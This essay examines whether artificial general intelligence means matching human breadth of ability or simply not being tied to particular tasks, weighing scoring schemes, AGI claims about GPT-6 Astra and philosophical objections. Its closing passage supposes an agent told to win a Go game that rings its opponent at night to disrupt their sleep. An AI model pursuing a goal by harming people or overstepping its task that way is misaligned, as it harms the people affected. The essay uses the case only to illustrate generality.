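# Is general intelligence human-level breadth or the absence of narrow specialisation?

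## Narrow and general: what the dispute is about

General intelligence is the capacity to deal with many different kinds of problem, as opposed to skill at one kind. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an artificial system that has this capacity. Almost everyone who uses the term agrees that a chess computer is not AGI, but they disagree about what it lacks. Some hold that a system is general only if it can handle roughly the range of problems a human can. Others call a system general once it is no longer tied to particular tasks, even if it does most things worse than a person would.

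On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra might mark the arrival of AGI. He closed the briefing by welcoming them to "the AGI era", Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train Astra, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and publishes a journal on AGI, found no definition, test or threshold in either statement, as it reported in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

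Huang had used a criterion in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and he answered that it already could. Kahn (2026) writes in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that few AI researchers accept this as a definition of AGI, partly because building a business may not involve many of the things a human mind can do. Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the September post did not mention the billion-dollar company. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied to the post within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

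Brockman's position is less clear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, sets his remark "I think we're there" beside OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) treats this as the definition Brockman was using, though none of his remarks quoted in either article contains it. He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, and he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the real question was whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs.

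"Smarter than humans" compares a system with people, but a system can be described as able to "learn and adapt" without that comparison. Two people could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one is judging it against humans and the other is judging whether it can learn and adapt.

### Narrow systems, classifiers and categories

A classifier is a system that assigns each input to one of a list of categories, also called labels. For example, a program that identifies birds in photographs might have 200 labels, one for each species on a list its makers gave it.

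A narrow system, or specialist, can do one task or a fixed set of tasks, and cannot take on others unless someone rebuilds it or retrains it on different examples. A program that names the bird in a picture is narrow in this sense. Given a picture of a robin, it answers "robin". Given a picture of a teapot, it still names a bird, because it has no other answers to give unless its makers included a category for "none of these". It cannot count the birds in a picture or judge whether one of them looks ill.

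If the makers add a second program that recognises birdsong, the app does two tasks but is as narrow as before. Its set of tasks is still "fixed" because it grew only when somebody enlarged it. A narrow program can also be complex and good at its task, and the bird program could make fewer mistakes than any living ornithologist.

### Breadth and level

That last point depends on the difference between breadth and level, which people often confuse. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do or learn, and level is how well it does the tasks it can do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, published two weeks after Astra's release, describes level as a second dimension, independent of generality. His examples are pocket calculators, which are superhuman and narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word),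 which were barely articulate and, he writes, general. The two dimensions give four combinations.

| | Below human level | At or above human level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | A bird sorter that makes more mistakes than a keen birdwatcher | A pocket calculator; the chess computer Deep Blue |
| General | Candidate: the first large language models | Candidate: GPT-6 Astra, if Brockman and Huang are right |

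The top row is largely undisputed. The bottom row holds only candidates, and its left cell best separates the two camps. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first models that had language, because people could then ask a model to do an open-ended range of things. On his view, a system can be weak and still be general. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed in March 2026 that a system should at least match the median human in ten areas of cognition before anyone calls it AGI. By that rule the bottom-left cell must always be empty, because a system that falls below the human level in any of the ten areas is not AGI.

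An earlier group at the same laboratory, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues (2023), had taken the other side. Their paper, *Levels of AGI*, contains the best-known version of the grid. It divides systems into narrow and general, and grades each kind on six levels: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the group placed ChatGPT and Google's Gemini at "emerging AGI", which means doing about as well as an unskilled human, or somewhat better, over a wide range of nonphysical tasks, including learning new skills. Under this scheme, a system can be general at a low level. *Levels of AGI* does not specify which tasks to test, or how many a system must handle to count as general.

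Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) treat generality as a matter of degree in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. On that view, a grid with two columns, narrow and general, is too coarse. Deep Blue played only chess. A program that plays chess and Go is a little broader, and one that plays any board game from its written rules is broader still. It is hard to see where to draw the boundary between narrow and general among such programs. This objection seems right, but it leaves open what the degrees measure, and there are at least two possibilities.

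### Doing many tasks and learning new ones

A nature reserve might have two assistants. The first has 500 jobs built in and does all of them flawlessly, but it can't learn new ones. The second can do 20 jobs, most of them clumsily, but after a few demonstrations it can do a twenty-first that nobody had prepared it for. The first assistant is far broader by number of tasks, but the second is the one that could cope with a job nobody has thought of yet.

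François Chollet, a machine learning researcher, has built a series of tests around this distinction. He argues that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system learns new skills, not by what it already knows. In his ARC-AGI puzzles, the test-taker sees a few grids of coloured cells, each paired with a transformed version, works out the hidden rule and applies it to a new grid. The newest edition puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar environment, where it has to work out the goal for itself. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on this edition, depending on the software around the model.

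Ordinary exams do not separate narrow ability from general ability well. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that tests such as the bar exam cannot distinguish a machine that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. A person who passes the bar exam can very probably do many other things that lawyers do, but this may not be true of a machine that passes.

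People also disagree about what counts as learning. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery asked whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously, or whether it is enough for the model to write notes and consult them later. Brockman regarded this as an engineering detail and said that notes had worked far better than anyone had reason to expect. Under the definition of a narrow system given above, a system that can take on a new kind of job by reading its own notes is not narrow, because it has not been retrained. If the notes only remind it of facts and preferences, its memory has improved, but it can't do any new kinds of job.

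### How one term came to carry two ideas

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" has two separate origins, and both criteria were present from the start. Kahn traces the first use to a little-noticed paper that Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference on nanotechnology. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that people could use in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". This definition takes humans as the standard for both breadth and level of ability.

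A few years later, Ben Goertzel, Cassio Pennachin and others were preparing a book on systems that could handle a wide range of problems. They wanted a name that would distinguish such systems from the machine learning of the day, in which a trained program could do only one task. Goertzel considered "real AI" and "strong AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", the term that caught on. He didn't know that Gubrud had already used it. Mitchell describes the term as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, which had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, told Scientific American that the term worked as a pejorative because it made everyone with a limited goal look unserious. She pointed out that much of that limited work later helped advance the field.

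Goertzel's definition in the book requires a system to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solve a variety of complex problems, and be able to learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built. The definition does not mention humans, and Goertzel has kept to this view, telling Musser in 2026 that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Legg, who had proposed the word to mark a contrast with narrow programs, later tied it to human ability. In 2025 he defined AGI as an artificial agent that can do the sorts of mental work people ordinarily manage, and called this the natural minimum bar.

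While every working program was narrow, nobody had to choose between "not narrow" and "as capable as a human", because people were the one familiar example of both and no machine was an example of either. The companies then wrote the human comparison into their founding documents. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which sets the level above the human one and limits the range to paid work. Scholars also often treat the two ideas as one subject. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) surveys definitions of AGI and of "human-level AI" together, on the grounds that both belong to a single long history of trying to match human intelligence. That is reasonable for a history of the ambition, but it classes a definition like Goertzel's, which makes no reference to humans, as one of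 human-level AI.

### Two criteria and three disagreements

A system meets the human-breadth criterion for generality only if it covers roughly the range of human abilities. It meets the non-specialisation criterion if its competence is not confined to particular tasks, whatever the level of that competence.

Anyone who adopts the human-breadth criterion has to say whose range counts. The DeepMind researchers of 2026 would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety chose "a well-educated adult" (OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on their scale in 2025). Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks, including writing a screenplay of Oscar calibre, and Forrester objects with some justice that several of them call for something closer to superintelligence. Another question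 is whether physical tasks should count. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, is usually credited with the test of walking into a stranger's house and making coffee. By Mitchell's account, people dropped such tasks from definitions of AGI once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling with physical objects, leaving only what a human can do at a computer. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out without giving a reason, although such tasks look no harder to measure than mental ones. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the whole exercise because, in her view, no intelligence, natural or artificial, is general.

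People also disagree about whether a collection of specialised systems can count as general intelligence. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof that would settle the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased OpenAI model generated the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society warned against crediting Astra with what several systems had done together. That is fair if the claim is about Astra. But someone who cares only about what the company's systems can do together might ask why it matters which of them did what, and might ask the same about a thousand narrow programs behind one interface.

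The bird program also illustrates the last disagreement. Suppose its makers extend the list from 200 species to 10,000, then add mammals, vehicles and kitchen equipment. The program still only picks a label for a photograph, and both camps would call it narrow. But if generality comes in degrees and increases with range, someone has to explain why this wider range doesn't make the program more general. The reason might be that new categories are not new tasks, though that is not obvious. Telling herons from storks and telling forklifts from tractors look like different tasks, and many problems could be recast as choosing a label from a long enough list.

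## The view that general intelligence means human breadth

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, published their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They argued that a machine that stores and manipulates symbols has everything it needs for "general intelligent action", by which they meant the same scope of intelligence that we see in human action. They explained that in any real situation, such a system can behave in a way that serves its ends and adapts to the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. This definition first compares the system with people, then describes its adaptability without mentioning them. The difference had no practical consequences in 1976, because no machine came close to meeting either description.

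Supporters of the human-breadth criterion have kept the first part and turned it into a list of abilities that a system must have.

### Why people are the standard

Nothing can do every conceivable task, so "general" has to mean general over some range. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use the human range because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that humans are an example, except for a few people such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers humans specialists. Anyone who rejects the human range has to propose another and explain why it matters.

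A human standard also makes claims about AGI easier to check than Brockman's "gray, fuzzy thing" does. Psychologists have spent more than a century testing people's memory, reasoning, perception and so on, and working out which abilities the tests measure. If a company announces AGI, a sceptic can give its system the same kinds of test and name the ones it fails.

The most interesting argument is that abilities depend on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. A system that forgets everything at the end of each conversation might write an excellent project plan on Monday, but on Tuesday it couldn't say which parts its manager had rejected. It would lack only one ability on the list but would fail at most jobs. This is a reason to require the whole human range rather than just a large share of it.

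But the argument only supports requiring abilities that others depend on, and some human abilities aren't like that. A system with no sense of rhythm, for example, would lose very little else. So the argument gives good reason to put memory on the list, but little reason to include everything humans can do.

### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of its thinking. To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that most major IQ tests follow. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests together when the same people tend to do well on them. General intelligence is at the top of the hierarchy, broad abilities such as visual processing are below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning,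 are at the bottom.

The team adapted this map into ten domains and made each worth ten points, so a total of 100 means AGI. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | One of the tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
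| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fit three cities and a meeting into a 14-day trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a film from last weekend's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape cannot be folded into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
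| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain divides its ten points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) is worth four points, deduction is worth two, theory of mind (working out what somebody else knows or believes) is worth two, and planning is worth one. The last point is for adaptation, which is tested with a card-sorting task where the test-taker has to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 scored seven, losing two points on induction and one on adaptation.

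These totals depend on human judgement, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed exam and expect different graders to reach different estimates. A difference of a point or two between models therefore means little. The 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is much harder to attribute to generous marking, since 17 of those points come from three domains in which GPT-4 scored nothing.

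The equal weights have some odd results. Speed counts as much as mathematics, and drawing circles with a mouse counts as much as planning. The team chose equal weights to favour breadth and accepts that other weightings could be reasonable. The choice affects the total less than one might expect. GPT-5, for example, would score 60% without the speed domain.

The zero for long-term memory storage matters more. Neither model could learn something in one session and use it in another. Users worked around this by giving a model large amounts of text at the start of each task, such as all the code for a program, or by letting it search for information. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality that breaks down when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. GPT-5 still got full marks in mathematics, so the lack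 of long-term memory did not disable its other abilities within a single conversation, but it does impair longer work.

### Whether strengths can make up for a gap

Averaging the ten ability scores lets a point gained in mathematics cancel a point lost in memory, although being better at mathematics doesn't help a system remember. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They describe a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, say that a form of amnesia would severely limit it, and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) goes further and changes how the scores are combined.

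He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalised means. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores, written as fractions between 0 and 1, the generalised mean is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

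Suppose a system is tested in two domains and scores 90% in one and 10% in the other. Its arithmetic mean is 50%, its geometric mean is 30% and its harmonic mean is 18%. A system that scores 50% in both domains gets 50% on all three measures.

Fourati's main measure combines these. He calculates the generalised mean for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. In his paper, GPT-5 has an arithmetic mean of 58% (one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give), a geometric mean of 16% and a combined score of 24%. GPT-4 gets 27%, 0% and 7% respectively. Fourati concludes that both models are much further from general intelligence than their arithmetic means suggest.

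However, Fourati's figures depend heavily on how he treats a score of zero. A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth, which he describes as small enough not to affect the scores. The floor doesn't change GPT-5's nine non-zero scores, but its size has a large effect on the geometric mean, even though the models' abilities stay the same. GPT-5 has one zero, so raising the floor from one millionth to one per cent multiplies the product of its ten scores by 10,000. The tenth root of 10,000 is about 2.5, so GPT-5's geometric mean rises from 16% to about 39%, and its combined score rises from 24% to about 36%. GPT-4 has four zeros, and its geometric mean rises from 0.2% to about 9%.

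Neither floor has a strong justification, but one per cent is closer to the precision of the data. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, so the smallest success they can record is a tenth of a domain. Their scores can't distinguish a system that remembers nothing from one that remembers one fact in a hundred, let alone one in a million.

The floor also distorts Fourati's projection for a future model. He imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from zero to 30% while its other scores stay the same. Its arithmetic mean would rise by three points. Its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%, and more than half of that gain would come from the first percentage point of memory storage. It is hard to believe that this first point would help a system more than the next 29 combined.

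As a check on his measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier edition of Chollet's puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the percentage on a set of puzzles depends on how hard its makers made them, and an easier set would have agreed better with the arithmetic mean.

Fourati is still right to object to the ordinary average, because it can't distinguish a system that is mediocre at everything from one that is excellent at most things and incapable of one. But we can't determine from the scores how large the penalty for a gap should be. His formula can also be used on lists that don't describe human abilities. He applies it to 17 ordinary AI benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets 67%. A score like this reflects human abilities only if the list does, so it matters how people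 choose the list.

### A profile instead of a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of averages by not adding up the scores. The Google DeepMind proposal from March, which Shane Legg co-wrote, also divides human cognition into ten parts. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

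A system and a large sample of people would take the same private tests under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show, for each faculty, what percentage of the people the system outperformed. Burnell and colleagues write that lagging behind humans in even one faculty would show that a system can't match the generality of human intelligence.

The two lists overlap, but they differ enough that a system could pass one and fail the other. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the total score, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues also treat metacognition, attention and social cognition as separate categories, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not. Both teams drew on decades of research into human minds, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the differences. A human standard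 does provide a checkable list, but it provides more than one.

The schemes also differ on workarounds. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and judge what it accomplishes rather than how. They would credit an AI agent with remembering if it used its own notes to pick up last week's work. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more likely to call the notes a contortion. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that, under their approach, a test of historical knowledge stops measuring memory once the system can search the internet. They suggest settling such cases test by test, and giving the people in the sample the same tools.

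Nobody can yet use the framework to decide whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The paper's profiles are of three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

### What newer models still get wrong

GPT-5's score of 57% is now more than a year old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. When they published the definition in October 2025, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. The barriers they named were abstract reasoning, intuitive physics, memory for spatial layouts, false statements and continual learning.

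*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence about unevenness. It gave 18 models 544 easy questions of 20 kinds, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with one original and three variants that change names, wording or layout but keep the same kind of problem.

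On a single attempt, the best five models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency by having each model answer every question six times and calculating the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, would all be right. This measure is severe, because a model that gets five out of six right has only a one-in-three chance of passing. A family counts as solved only if the model passes on all four questions. By this measure, the best five averaged 85.8%.

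Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. The high share is partly expected, since 58% of the questions include an image. But GPT-5 also scored badly on visual processing in 2025, so the weakness seems to have lasted through several generations of models.

The results are weaker evidence about breadth than they might seem. Each of the best five models solved at least one question in every family when it had several attempts, so none of them entirely lacked any of the 20 abilities. They lacked reliability, which is a matter of level. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and discarded those that fewer than three out of four people could solve. Even after that filtering, a single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which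 is below the best models' score on one attempt. All four people were right on 86 of the 136 original questions, or 63%. No person answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

Every question on the exam stands alone, so the exam also doesn't test long-term memory, the ability that GPT-5 lacked entirely.

### Enough breadth, without the whole list

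In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current large language models have general intelligence. They use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Hendrycks and colleagues also define general intelligence by comparison with people, but they reach the opposite conclusion.

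Their main argument is based on what we expect of individual people. In an article Johnson wrote for the university, Chen points out that no human knows everything or can solve every problem. It would be unfair to require this of a machine. On this view, general intelligence requires sufficient breadth (ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and sufficient depth (strong performance within them), but not perfection, a human-like way of thinking or mastery of every task.

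Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence. The lowest includes basic literacy and ordinary conversation. Earlier research at their university found that people in a Turing test, who chat by text and guess whether the other party is human, judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the real humans to be. The middle level includes gold-medal results at olympiads and solutions to PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which almost no human has made. They conclude that the best models had met the first two levels, and that if individual humans have general intelligence, so do these models.

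This is a good argument against anyone who demands perfection, but it is less convincing against someone worried about a missing ability. We credit a stranger with general intelligence after a short conversation because we know a lot about people, including that their abilities tend to go together, and this lets us infer abilities we haven't tested. A person with full marks in mathematics, for example, could almost certainly tell you what you discussed yesterday. GPT-5's scores show that the same inference is risky for a machine.

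Several philosophers raised other objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Daniel Story thought the argument used two standards. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call it anthropocentric bias when critics object that some human tasks require a body. They argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Story replied that the alien might be intelligent and still not meet their definition, since it would lack motor control.

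The word "almost" in the definition allows some exceptions, and Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out motor skills. Even so, I think Story has found a real difficulty. Chen and colleagues want to separate what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have. To do that, they need an idea of intelligence that doesn't come from the list of human abilities, and once they have one, it is unclear why they still need the list.

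Will Conner objected that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't set their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine answering accurately only when asked. Conner found this comparison unconvincing because it assumes that intelligence doesn't require goals, which is the point in dispute.

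Tim Maudlin's objection applies to every test of behaviour. In principle, an enormous table that paired each possible question with a good answer could handle any task done by typing, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin concludes that we need to know something about how a system produces its answers, and that we reasonably assume more about other people because they have brains like ours. His example shows that human breadth isn't sufficient for general intelligence, but it leaves open whether breadth is necessary. It also doesn't show that a language model works like the table.

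Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, so we need not infer understanding or intelligence. This seems to me the weaker version of the objection, because if neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of brain cells, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent.

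Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the most detailed answer in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that companies train their models to do well on them, and that good scores often fail to carry over to slightly different conditions. They also cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people became less confident and the models usually didn't. This counts directly against the models having human breadth, because knowing when you might be wrong is a human ability, which Burnell and colleagues would test under metacognition.

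Their historical argument is only half right. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that people who treat benchmark scores as evidence of AGI have weakened the term. Goertzel's definition fits that account, but Gubrud's older one used human ability as the standard. Newer results also quickly undercut their doubts about AI in mathematics. They had dismissed AI's solutions to some open problems as fast recombination of known techniques. By November, Kelly and colleagues could point to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

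Marcus signed both this reply and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. The two fit together awkwardly, because the definition relies on tests that isolate particular abilities, and the reply criticises benchmarks for doing that. Hendrycks and colleagues try to limit the problem by asking graders to reword questions and by treating success on any one dataset as insufficient.

### Which human?

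Chen and colleagues compare AI with individual people, Hendrycks and colleagues with a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues with a sample of adults who finished secondary school. The same system can count as generally intelligent under one of these comparisons but not another.

The "well-educated adult" standard is more demanding than it sounds. The sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto (a pose with the weight on one leg) in ancient sculpture. Few graduates could answer all three. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area they test, not just someone with a degree. They also say it does not represent the combined knowledge of all educated people.

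An adult who is average at everything is unusual, so the average adult is a harder standard to match than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the median in any faculty as a significant weakness. By definition, half of the sample falls below the median in each faculty, so at least half would have a weakness somewhere. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real proportion would be higher, but most people would probably still have a weakness. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty. At most one person in a hundred could match that profile, and quite possibly nobody could.

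This is awkward for supporters of the human-breadth criterion, who began by treating people as the agreed example of general intelligence. They could reply that the criterion is a standard for machines, and that a machine meant to take over any mental task a person might do needs the strengths of many people. That requirement is sensible for such a machine, but it no longer describes what makes an individual person's intelligence general.

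Requiring an expert in every field makes the problem worse, as no such person exists. So does comparing AI with all humans together, because if only humanity as a whole had enough breadth to count as general, no individual would have general intelligence. There is still a serious argument for looking beyond individuals. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, and a surgeon does depend on other people's discoveries, instruments and training.

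In the blog post *Turing cycles*, a critic of Chen and colleagues suggests that the question itself is the problem. On this view, human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. A list of separate scores describes this better than a single verdict. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant" for AI systems that are superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. Such a system never goes through a stage of being simply human-level.

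The remaining option is to compare AI with any ordinary individual, including people with serious gaps in their abilities. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compared language models' failure to recall earlier conversations with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory, and did not think such a deficit would rule out general intelligence. Most people would agree about a human patient, even one who might score close to zero for long-term memory storage. If the patient can still reason through an unfamiliar problem during a conversation, that seems a better reason to call their intelligence general than the number of abilities they have kept. Hendrycks and colleagues test this ability under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth ten points out of 100.

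## The view that general intelligence means not being tied to particular tasks

The non-specialisation criterion emphasises the ability to reason through an unfamiliar problem, which a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome can keep. Goertzel's definition of AGI and Chollet's measure of learning efficiency are similar in spirit. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. Bakshi words this to exclude narrow specialists, and warns against mistaking human intelligence, the one example we have, for a definition.

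### What people learn and chimpanzees don't

A well-known argument for the criterion, from writing on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), compares humans with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. A person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb of supports inside it, although evolution gave nobody an instinct for either. People also worked out special relativity, which natural selection can't have prepared our ancestors for. Chimpanzees learn far fewer new kinds of thing, although they share about 95% of our DNA and have brains about a third the size of ours. So some set of factors in the human brain lets us learn a huge variety of domains that aren't built in, and on this view that capacity is general intelligence.

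Humans probably have more than a longer list of separate talents, because they outdo chimpanzees at sailing, metalwork, algebra and fencing, and evolution didn't select for most of these. An ancient Greek would have seen little in common between a ship captain's work and a smith's, but if they had nothing in common, it would be a strange coincidence that one species became better at both. It is more likely that tasks that look different share underlying problems, such as breaking a long plan into steps or correcting a movement while making it, and that human brains became better at those.

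This comparison between species also shows a gap in factor analysis, the method behind Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. An ability that everyone has to the same degree produces no differences in test scores, so factor analysis can't detect it. A study of why some pigeons fly faster than others wouldn't tell the designer of the first aeroplane how birds stay in the air. Likewise, whatever separates humans from chimpanzees might be largely undetectable from the differences between humans.

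The argument's weak point is its choice of achievements, since no one person worked out how to build a skyscraper. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that humans are distinctive because they copy each other accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations. If he is right, part of the gap between a skyscraper and a chimpanzee's nest comes from thousands of years of accumulated culture, and the gap between an individual human brain and a chimpanzee's is smaller than it looks. That gap is still large, though. A chimpanzee raised in a human home is surrounded by the same culture as a child but doesn't learn to read or keep accounts.

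### A general mind weaker than a human's

General intelligence, the capacity to learn a very wide variety of domains, doesn't necessarily bring roughly human performance. This is easy to overlook because humans are the only species we know of that has it. Our overall level also depends on specialised abilities we inherited for walking, running, throwing stones and outwitting each other. A mind without these abilities could still be generally intelligent, but it would do worse than a person at most things. It would be unlike any mind we have met, including that of a person with a disability.

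The chimpanzee argument shows that working on a very wide variety of problems and performing about as well as a human are different properties, and that we can't learn from a single species whether the two must go together, so it is a mistake to use "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms. The argument doesn't prove that a mind could have one property without the other.

The first large language models are the obvious candidates for a weak general mind, as Agüera y Arcas argued. Whether they qualify depends on how we compare a machine's training with an animal's life. If training is like childhood, a model trained on most of the internet has learned an enormous variety of domains and easily qualifies. If training is like evolution, everything the model has learned by the end of it counts as built in, and what matters is what it can learn afterwards. The second reading fits the criterion better,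 because the argument concerns domains a system had no knowledge of when it was switched on. GPT-5 does less well on this reading, since it could learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in a conversation but retained nothing for the next conversation.

### AlphaGo and an opponent's sleep

The criterion excludes programs such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In a sense it pursued a goal, since it chose moves that led towards a win. But it could only plan among legal Go moves, and it couldn't learn about anything else.

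Suppose somebody gives a general agent the task of winning a particular game of Go. The agent might learn that its opponent is human, that people play worse when they are tired, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services will place calls. It could then ring the opponent in the middle of the night. This plan requires knowledge of psychology, sleep and telephones, all of which lie outside the game, and it fails if the agent lacks any one of them.

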